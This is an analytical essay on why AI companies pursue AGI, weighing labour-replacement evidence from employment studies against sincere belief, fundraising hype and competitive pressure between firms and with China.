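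Young workers' employment fell by about 11% in the occupations most exposed to AI and grew by 10% in the rest, according to The Indian Express' *Entry-level employment falls 19% in most AI-exposed jobs, Stanford study finds* (2026). The 19% is how far the exposed group fell behind the other, though people often misread it as the share of jobs that disappeared. If each group began with 100 young workers, the exposed group would now have 89 and the other 110. The exposed group would be 21 workers short of keeping pace, or 19% of 110. Of those 21, 11 are jobs lost and 10 are growth that the group missed.

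The gap arose mainly because employers hired fewer young people, which fits what Anthropic's customers described. The falls were also concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them, while employment was flat or rising in those where people mostly use it to help them do the tasks themselves. This is probably the best statistical evidence that AI is replacing some labour, because a general slump in office hiring wouldn't obviously produce that difference.

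A rise in interest rates could still have hurt the kinds of company that employ many young programmers. To test for this, the November 2025 version, *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (2025), compared workers within the same firm at the same time. If a bank hires less because borrowing is expensive, it should hire fewer junior security guards as well as fewer junior analysts. The paper still found a gap of about 14%. In the August revision, however, these within-firm estimates varied more with the details of the method, according to InfoCom's *Stanford* (2026).

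The researchers don't claim to have proved that AI caused the gap. It shrinks when they account for education, some of the trends began before generative AI was widespread, and the gap is larger in ADP's records than in national surveys. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) presents evidence that the risk of unemployment in exposed occupations began rising in early 2022, months before ChatGPT came out that November. But the gap among young workers has kept widening long after interest rates peaked, which is hard to explain by events in early 2022 alone.

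### Why other studies find little

The best-known study to find almost no effect is *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), by the economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard. They surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations and linked the answers to official records of pay and hours. They then compared workers whose employers encouraged chatbot use with similar workers whose employers didn't. Chatbots saved users about 3% of their time on average, but had no measurable effect on pay or hours in any of the occupations. The estimates were precise enough to rule out average effects larger than 1%.

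Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, examined official US survey data for summer 2026, when a new class of graduates was looking for work. They found that unemployment among recent graduates had not risen significantly relative to unemployment among older graduates or young people without degrees. This was still true when they also counted people who wanted a job but had stopped looking.

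| Study | Comparison | Data up to | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* | Young Americans in more and less exposed jobs | June 2026 | Employment gap of 19% |
| Anthropic's study, as reported by City AM | Americans in more and less exposed jobs | Early 2026 | No significant rise in unemployment, but young people's rate of starting exposed jobs down about 14% |
| Fairlie and Wu | Recent graduates with other groups | August 2026 | No significant rise in relative unemployment |
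| Humlum and Vestergaard | Danish workers whose employers did and didn't encourage chatbots | 2024 | No measurable effect on pay or hours |

These results conflict less than they seem to. A graduate who works in a café after failing to find a programming job isn't unemployed, so Fairlie and Wu wouldn't detect the change, but the payroll data would show one fewer young programmer. Averages across an occupation can also hide an effect on one age group. If people aged 22 to 25 make up 8% of an occupation, a 19% shortfall among them lowers its total employment by only about 1.5%, which is hard to distinguish from ordinary fluctuations.

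Humlum and Vestergaard mostly followed people who already had jobs, so they could have missed employers who stopped hiring juniors without reducing the pay or hours of existing staff. Their data also end before AI agents became common. An employer has little reason to cut a position when a chatbot saves a worker a little over an hour a week, but might have one when an agent can finish a day's programming alone.

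Any effect of AI on jobs should appear early among freelancers, since clients can stop giving them work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites research that found a sharp fall in demand for freelance writing and translation after ChatGPT's release, while demand for machine-learning programming rose by 24%. AI also appears to have reduced employment in American call centres, which Goldman Sachs found was 39% below its earlier trend, though companies had been moving that work abroad for years.

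The evidence is consistent with AI having a limited effect, mainly on beginners, contractors and work that is easy to specify. It is still uncertain how much of the 19% gap AI caused.

### What job losses can reveal about aims

Employment data can be used to test the claim that employers will pay for AI only if it lets them cut their wage bills, but it can't show what an AI company wants. Mechanize hopes to automate all work and has had no visible effect on unemployment, while the customers of a company with no such aim may lay people off.

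Customers now pay roughly $200 billion a year for AI. If each of the 208,000 announced layoffs saved an employer $100,000 a year and AI companies received half, replaced wages would bring them about $10 billion, or 5% of their sales. Even if employers had also left five vacancies unfilled for every announced layoff, that share would be only about 31%. The true share could be higher, because the layoff count covers only the United States while the sales are worldwide. Still, much of the money probably comes from other sources, such as extra output, software budgets or spending by employers who hope to save later.

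Today's buyers are a poor guide to 2030, however, because the companies are building for models that don't exist yet. *'AI Labor Disruption'* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs expects AI to displace about 9% of American workers over ten years. That is about 15 million people, many of whom would find other work. If each job cost an employer $80,000 a year and half the saving went to AI companies, those companies would earn $600 billion a year. If spending follows current forecasts, the data centres would need at least $2.4 trillion in yearly sales by 2030, and the $600 billion would cover at most a quarter of that. The rest would have to come from other countries, from new output, or from replacing far more workers than Goldman Sachs expects.

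## Other explanations: belief, fundraising and competition

### Sincere belief

DeepMind's founders chose AGI as their aim in 2010, before there was much money in AI. AI companies raised $45 million that year and $310 million in 2015, the year OpenAI began, according to the research firm CB Insights. *AI Generated Business* (2024), journalist Brian Merchant's report for the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, cites those figures and also an OECD figure of $31 billion for 2015, which must count far more companies as AI start-ups. Either way, investors mostly backed narrow AI for uses such as manufacturing, so AGI was an odd choice for someone who mainly wanted to get rich.

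Shane Legg, one of those founders, estimated in 2011 a 50% chance of AGI by 2028. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) lists this among the shifting forecasts that always keep AGI just out of reach. But 2028 is now close, and Demis Hassabis's October 2026 forecast of two to three years gives nearly the same date. Founders who only meant to mislead investors would have been unwise to choose a date that people could check within their own careers.

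Altman's early private messages also match what he wrote in public. In February 2015 he wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. In May he emailed Elon Musk that people almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI, so it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". But Altman was also pitching a joint laboratory to Musk, a billionaire who had already called AI "our biggest existential threat".

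An executive who warns that AI might kill people risks frightening customers and inviting regulation, which makes the warnings look sincere. Merchant accepts that many of the people involved believe the warnings, but argues that the warnings still work as marketing because managers want to harness a product that sounds all-powerful. In February 2019 OpenAI held back a text generator it considered too dangerous to release, and got more press attention than it had at any time since its own launch. A month later it announced a new structure that would let it take investors' money, and in July Microsoft invested $1 billion.

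Several of the companies with the most to sell dismissed such warnings, which suggests that the warnings did not generally help sales. Mark Zuckerberg described fears of an AI takeover as closer to hysteria in 2016, and Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder, called them overhyped in 2018. Altman's own warnings softened as OpenAI gained customers, and by November 2023 he was saying he didn't think humanity would go extinct. The warnings had probably become a liability by then, though they may well have helped when OpenAI mainly needed donors and idealistic researchers.

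A founder can also believe in AGI and profit from the belief, as Greg Brockman's private notes suggest. Investors may also favor sincere believers. Suppose 100 people are thinking of starting an AI company, and ten of them expect AGI within five years. If investors looking for enormous returns fund only those ten, every funded founder is sincere, but their forecasts reflect the investors' preferences as well as the evidence. Many researchers did not share the founders' confidence. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence surveyed nearly 500 researchers for a report published in March 2025, and 76% thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce AGI, according to the AI Now Institute. Models have improved greatly since then, so the founders may turn out to be right.

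Ilya Sutskever's company, Safe Superintelligence, shows how hard it is to separate belief from fundraising. Sutskever passed up easy revenue to work on superintelligence, as a believer would, but he also raised a lot of money by promising to build it. Investors valued the company at $30 billion in early 2025, before it had a product.

The belief explanation predicts that a company will give up money to pursue AGI even when no rival is forcing it to. Clear examples are rare because most of these companies have had rivals from the start. Google gave up revenue by keeping computers for research instead of renting them to cloud customers, but it was also trying to keep up with OpenAI and Anthropic.

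### Critics who accept the sincerity

Some of the harshest critics of the AGI race think its leaders mean what they say. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who formerly co-led Google's AI ethics team, and the philosopher Émile P. Torres coined the acronym TESCREAL for seven overlapping movements: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. The first four hope people will use technology to outgrow their biology and, in some versions, to settle the universe. Rationalists try to reason better, effective altruists try to do the most good with their time and money, and longtermists give great moral weight to the far future. In the encyclopedia entry *TESCREAL*, Torres argues that the race to build AGI grew out of these ideas.

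Torres, who used to belong to the movement, calls it a secular religion. Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?* (2026) lists the parallels, which include immortality, a paradise without suffering, and a last judgement in the form of an AI apocalypse. Altman has credited Eliezer Yudkowsky, the writer who founded the rationalist forum LessWrong, with getting many people interested in AGI and with being "critical in the decision" to start OpenAI. Yudkowsky now wants AI development shut down. In a 2023 discussion with Gebru, transcribed in Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, Torres said that people who want to stop AI and people who want to speed it up share much the same vision of utopia, and disagree mainly about how likely AGI is to kill everyone before that utopia arrives.

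Gebru and Torres object to the vision itself. DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a summary from Gebru's research institute, traces it to the twentieth-century eugenics movement. It also argues that the resulting AI systems harm marginalised people and centralise power, while talk of "safety" helps their makers avoid accountability. The historical link is real, since Julian Huxley, the biologist who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957, was an outspoken eugenicist. But an idea's origins are weak evidence of what its present supporters want, and the complaint about accountability doesn't depend on this history.

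Seth Lazar, a philosopher at the Australian National University, told Religion News Service that the TESCREAL account is highly polemical and leaves out strands of AI's history that don't fit. Ozy Brennan, a rationalist writer, objects to grouping the investor Marc Andreessen with people who worry about AI safety. Andreessen expects AI to transform the world as the internet did, whereas many of Brennan's friends think it could kill everyone or make them immortal. An investor with Andreessen's expectations has ordinary commercial reasons to fund AI, but those reasons don't explain why someone would help build something they fear might end humanity.

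Shared ideals explain the founding of the AGI laboratories much better than they explain the spending of the established companies. Effective altruists helped fund Anthropic, and one of the best known, Holden Karnofsky, is married to its president and now works there. The movement has no similar ties to Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, or to the company's data centres.

### Fundraising and authority

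Merchant argues that AGI took the place of a business plan at OpenAI, which in 2019 still had no idea how it would make money. Interest rates had been low for most of a decade, and investors were used to backing companies such as Uber and WeWork through years of losses, so a company with a good enough story could raise money without profits. Musk understood this early. In November 2015 he advised his co-founders to write OpenAI's launch announcement for the general public, because there was "a lot of value" in having people root for them, and to add a more technical version for recruiting.

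As evidence, Merchant compared OpenAI's press releases, blog posts and interviews with its funding history. OpenAI published the Charter that made AGI its mission in April 2018, two months after announcing that Musk was leaving and that it was looking for more funders. When Microsoft invested in July 2019, OpenAI put AGI in the headline of its announcement. In May 2024, while the actress Scarlett Johansson was accusing OpenAI of imitating her voice, the company announced that it was training a model that would take it further along its "path to AGI".

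The pattern is suggestive, but Merchant didn't count how often OpenAI talked about AGI when it wasn't raising money. If a company raises money once a year and a critic counts any statement made within three months before or after a deal, half of the company's statements would seem tied to fundraising even if their timing were random. The pattern also didn't hold in January 2023, when OpenAI and Microsoft announced a $10 billion deal, far larger than the earlier ones, without mentioning AGI. Merchant's explanation is that ChatGPT was already attracting all the attention OpenAI needed.

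Merchant also recalls that John McCarthy said he coined the term "artificial intelligence" while trying to get money for a summer study in 1956. He got the money, and the field he named eventually produced today's models, so a term can help raise money and still describe something people later build.

The AI Now Institute argues that claims about AGI bring companies authority as well as money. It calls AGI "the argument to end all other arguments", because a technology that will supposedly solve everything can justify almost any expense or harm in the meantime. It cites Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, who has argued for building more data centres despite their effect on the climate, because AI is more likely than people to solve climate change. An official who accepts this reasoning has little reason to ask whether a particular data centre is worth its electricity.

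Barfield (2025) reported in *Startups and academics clash* that many researchers regarded companies' claims about AGI as marketing spin. That was easier to believe in early 2025 than it is now. When Merchant wrote, OpenAI expected annual revenue of $3.4 billion and Anthropic expected $850 million. By autumn 2026, OpenAI's sales were running at about 15 times that figure and Anthropic's at about 80 times. Businesses pay for models that can do a day's programming, whatever they think of AGI. The AI Now Institute's claim that AI can only reflect and remix what people have already made is also harder to believe now, because models have since proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades.

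So neither company uses AGI as a substitute for a business model any more, though both still need investors. Their rapid growth shows that the products are useful, but not that AGI is close or that investors will get all their money back.

Fundraising probably doesn't fully explain why companies promise AGI. Meta didn't need outside money when it announced its pursuit of superintelligence in 2025, because its advertising business could still pay for its data centres. Its investors disliked the extra spending, so Zuckerberg can't have made the announcement mainly to please them. He may have been trying to impress researchers he wanted to hire, which would fit Merchant's broader view of AGI as a recruitment tool.

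The simplest version of the hype argument, that companies talk about AI without investing in it, fits other firms better than the AGI developers. *Talk, Walk, and Market Response* (2026) compared how much Chinese companies talked about AI with their later investment in it. Companies that talked more tended to invest more, but a company that increased its talk didn't reliably increase its investment afterwards. Among companies short of cash, more talk was followed by slightly less investment. The AGI developers have invested on an enormous scale, so the fundraising explanation for their talk has to be that it helps pay for the spending.

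### What the studies of AGI rhetoric examined

Belsunces Gonçalves coined the term "deep hype" for promises so grand and distant that nobody can test them now. Deep hype can last for decades because uncertainty protects it, whereas ordinary hype about a gadget collapses when the gadget disappoints. The paper identifies nine kinds of uncertainty. Four concern AGI itself: what it is, what it would be used for, when it will arrive and how it would make money. The others concern its effects on government, the economy, relations between countries, human survival and ethics. According to the paper, venture capitalists benefit from this vagueness because they can sell a share in an unlimited future.

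The paper draws on "a series of statements and documents" from AGI's leaders without explaining how the author chose them, so they can illustrate the theory but can't really test it. It also places an open letter calling for a pause in AI development after a Senate hearing, though the hearing took place two months after the letter. Some of the promises are testable, since OpenAI has set March 2028 as its target for an automated AI researcher and people will be able to argue about whether it succeeded.

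Barkett (2026), in *The Compulsory Imaginary*, read just two texts, but read them closely: Altman's *The Intelligence Age*, of about 1,000 words, and Dario Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*, of about 10,000. Both appeared in autumn 2024. Barkett found four moves in each:

1. The writer disclaims the role of prophet, then makes prophecies. Amodei criticises AI leaders who talk like prophets, and goes on to predict a doubling of the human lifespan.
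2. AGI appears as the next step in history instead of something that particular companies chose to build. Altman puts an "Intelligence Age" after the Stone, Agricultural and Industrial Ages.
3. The writer admits to risks, but the admission doesn't change the conclusion.
4. The company seems indispensable to the future in the essay, though the writer hardly mentions it as a business.

Barkett argues that two competitors would normally try to sound different, so the similarity must come partly from their companies' position. A company that builds something this powerful without a public mandate needs to explain why people should trust it to do so. Barkett thinks a simpler account, that chief executives write such essays to support their companies' valuations and calm regulators, is true but incomplete. The essays also help create the role of humanity's steward that the executives then claim.

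Another explanation for the similarity is that Amodei worked at OpenAI until December 2020. Two people who spent years in the same organisation, reading and arguing about the same ideas, could easily write similar essays. Barkett also had no comparison group, such as essays by academics who expect AGI but have nothing to sell. If those essays made the same moves, they would be weak evidence about companies. Barkett does not accuse either man of bad faith, and acknowledges that the method can't show whether readers were persuaded.

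*Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (Pérez-Urbina, 2025) applies a more systematic method to 14 texts by seven AI executives and investors, published between 2017 and 2025. It labels each sentence that expresses or resists excessive trust in technology, then adds up the labels per 1,000 words, giving double weight to the most important kinds. If a text scores 10 for trust and 5 for resistance, its overall score is the difference, 5. Resistance makes up 5 of the 15 points, so the text's balance is a third. A balance of a half would mean that trust and resistance were equal.

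The scores varied widely. Andreessen's essays were the most one-sided in favour of technology, while Amodei's 2023 remarks on Anthropic's safety policy leaned strongly the other way. Ten of the 14 texts combined a promise of near-utopia with the idea that technology drives progress. Enthusiasm generally rose after ChatGPT came out. This fits the fundraising explanation, since there was more money to raise, but it also fits sincere belief, since the technology had started to work. The sample leaves out Musk and Hassabis because neither had published anything long enough to qualify.

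Both studies cover the two essays from 2024 but reach different conclusions. Barkett found the same structure in each. Pérez-Urbina scored Altman's as strongly in favour of technology but classed Amodei's as a milder kind of optimism, because it contains real counterarguments and some non-technological solutions. They disagree because Pérez-Urbina counts every concession, while Barkett asks whether each one changed the writer's conclusion. Neither method can show why Amodei wrote his essay.

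### Competition

Google's researchers invented the transformer, the design behind ChatGPT, and the company had chatbots of its own. It didn't release one to rival OpenAI's, partly because it feared bad publicity, according to Merchant. When ChatGPT became a sensation at the end of 2022, Google declared a "code red" internally and rushed to release a competitor. The threat from OpenAI explains this sudden hurry, rather than fundraising or belief, since Google already had plenty of cash and Hassabis had wanted AGI for over a decade.

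Merchant likewise interprets Microsoft's early investments in OpenAI as a hedge against Google and Facebook, which were spending more on their own AI. If people start asking a chatbot for holiday advice instead of searching, Google loses the income from advertisements beside the search results. If a rival's cloud offers better models, businesses may move the rest of their computing there too. An established company can therefore have good reason to spend heavily on AI even if it expects no new profit.

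A simple game shows how this can trap two companies. Suppose A and B each make a profit of $50 billion a year. Investing heavily in AI costs $20 billion a year. If only one invests, it takes business worth $30 billion a year from the other. If both invest, neither gains any business. In each cell of the table, A's yearly profit comes first and B's second.

| | B holds back | B invests |
|---|---|---|
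| A holds back | $50 billion, $50 billion | $20 billion, $60 billion |
| A invests | $60 billion, $20 billion | $30 billion, $30 billion |

If B holds back, A makes $60 billion by investing and $50 billion by holding back. If B invests, A makes $30 billion by investing and $20 billion by holding back. So A should invest whether or not B does, and the same is true of B. They end up with $30 billion each, though each would have made $50 billion if neither had invested. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The table includes only the companies' profits, and their customers may well be better off because they get better products.

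Fear of rivals can justify a lot of spending, but only if the business at stake is worth more than the investment costs. If the cost rose to $35 billion a year while the business at stake stayed at $30 billion, both companies would do better to hold back, and the trap would disappear.

Alphabet may be getting near that limit. It plans to spend about $200 billion in 2026. By the earlier break-even method, that would cost about $51 billion a year in depreciation and a 10% return on the money, nearly a third of its current operating profit of about $162 billion a year. Alphabet might reasonably pay that to protect the rest. But three years of spending at that rate would cost $153 billion a year, almost the whole profit it was meant to protect, so Alphabet must also expect its data centres to bring in a good deal of new business.

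Companies also compete year after year, which ought to make restraint easier. Suppose companies A and B will each hold back until the other invests. If A invests first, it gains $10 billion in the first year but loses $20 billion in every later year, because B invests too. A company that looks even two years ahead should therefore hold back.

Real AI companies would face several obstacles to such a truce. Competition authorities could treat an agreement to limit investment as an illegal cartel. Companies can hide much of their research, and there are more than two of them. If the first company to have AGI would gain a permanent lead, the others might also be unable to punish it later for breaking the truce. That last obstacle applies only to people who think AGI is possible and fairly near, so the fiercest version of the race requires some sincere belief in AGI.

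The race also helps explain why Amodei can call for the whole industry to slow down while Anthropic keeps releasing models. In the game, each company would welcome a joint pause but would lose by pausing alone. But "somebody else will build it anyway" is a convenient argument for people who want to build AGI, and acting on it can make it true. Altman used this argument to propose OpenAI as an alternative to Google. Some of OpenAI's staff later left to found Anthropic, and Musk started xAI, so an attempt to keep one company from controlling AGI led to at least three more companies trying to build it.

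Competition explains how fast companies are spending better than it explains why they aim to build AGI. Google could have defended its search engine with a good chatbot and never mentioned AGI. Apple competes with Google and Microsoft too, yet it pays to use Google's models instead of trying to build AGI. A better chatbot threatens Apple's phone business less than it threatens Google's search advertising, so Apple's choice fits the competition explanation. But it also shows that a large technology company can stay out of the race.

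### Rivalry with China, and power as the prize

Companies and officials often extend the argument from rival firms to rival countries. Belsunces Gonçalves cites analysts at RAND, an American research organisation with close ties to the military, who compare AGI with nuclear technology and warn of an arms race with China. The same fear helps justify projects such as Stargate, the $500 billion data-centre plan. The AI Now Institute argues that under both Joe Biden and Donald Trump, the US government has mainly tried to push American AI companies ahead.

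The rivalry with China is real. Chinese companies are building strong models, and Alibaba has named AGI as its goal. But the argument also helps American companies that want cheaper electricity or fewer rules, even when the people making it sincerely fear China. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) examines six Senate hearings on AI from 2023 and 2024, with about 15 hours of testimony. Most of the 21 witnesses represented the technology industry, and Leach found participants dismissing some approaches to regulation as unworkable or even anti-American.

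In the 1980s the Reagan administration spent about $1 billion on the Strategic Computing Initiative, partly from fear that Japan would dominate AI. The AI Now Institute describes the programme as a failure even by its own standards, and notes that it too relied on scaling up computing power. This precedent is a fair warning that fear of a rival can make a weak plan look necessary. It is less useful for predicting how current AI efforts will turn out, because today's models already do work that customers pay for.

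Some critics think the companies are really after power. A company with the only AGI could undercut rivals in almost any industry, and a government might come to depend on it for defence or research. Insiders have also raised this concern. In 2017, OpenAI's founders worried that Musk's terms could give one person control of AGI. Belsunces Gonçalves points out that Altman also co-founded Worldcoin, which offers people digital identities for a world full of AI. Altman would then be selling both the technology that causes a problem and a remedy for it.

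The game between A and B would change if power were also at stake. A company that expected to lose its whole business, and perhaps its political influence, by coming second would pay far more than $20 billion a year to avoid it. Spending that looked too high for the profits at stake could still make sense to the people in charge. But a desire for power is hard to prove. Zuckerberg's control of Meta, for example, dates from long before the company's interest in superintelligence.

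### Which observations tell the explanations apart

In the table, "yes" means that an explanation gives a clear reason to expect the observation. A dash means that it gives no particular reason, though the two may be compatible.

| Observation | Labour replacement | Belief | Fundraising | Competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
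| Executives warn that AI will displace workers | Yes | Yes | Yes | – |
| Anthropic tells investors what all knowledge work is worth | Yes | Yes | Yes | – |
| Executives warn that AI could kill people | – | Yes | Yes | – |
| Google keeps computers for research instead of renting them out | – | Yes | – | Yes |
| Meta adopts superintelligence as a goal while it can pay its own way | – | Yes | – | Yes |
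| Amodei calls for a joint slowdown while Anthropic releases new models | – | Yes | – | Yes |
| DeepMind's founders choose AGI in 2010 | – | Yes | – | – |
| OpenAI stresses AGI around several funding deals | – | – | Yes | – |
| Google hurries out a chatbot after ChatGPT succeeds | – | – | – | Yes |
| Musk plans a software company that AI would run | Yes | – | – | – |

Seven of the 11 observations, including the most quoted ones, fit at least two explanations. The scale of the spending fits all four explanations, so it isn't evidence for any one of them over the others.

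The last four rows are more useful, but they aren't equally strong. Google's reaction to ChatGPT is the clearest evidence, because the company's behaviour changed within weeks while its cash and its leaders' beliefs stayed much the same. DeepMind's early commitment is also good evidence, though its founders were already looking for investors. OpenAI's timing is weaker evidence, because there is no count of what it said between deals. Musk's plan for Macrohard is a direct statement of intent, but the project has barely begun.

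Each of those four observations also concerns a different company. Google's hurry in 2022 does little to explain why Sutskever started a company with no product, nor do DeepMind's ideals in 2010 do much to explain why Amazon is building data centres now.

Companies' reactions to a binding limit on training larger models, with inspections they all trusted, would distinguish their motives better than any of this. A company driven mainly by fear of its rivals should welcome the limit, since it could stop spending without falling behind. One that depended on the promise of AGI to raise money should resist it. Believers would probably split, with those who most fear AGI supporting the limit and those most eager for its benefits opposing it. A company that mainly wanted to sell substitutes for workers might not mind much if its existing models were good enough to do the work.
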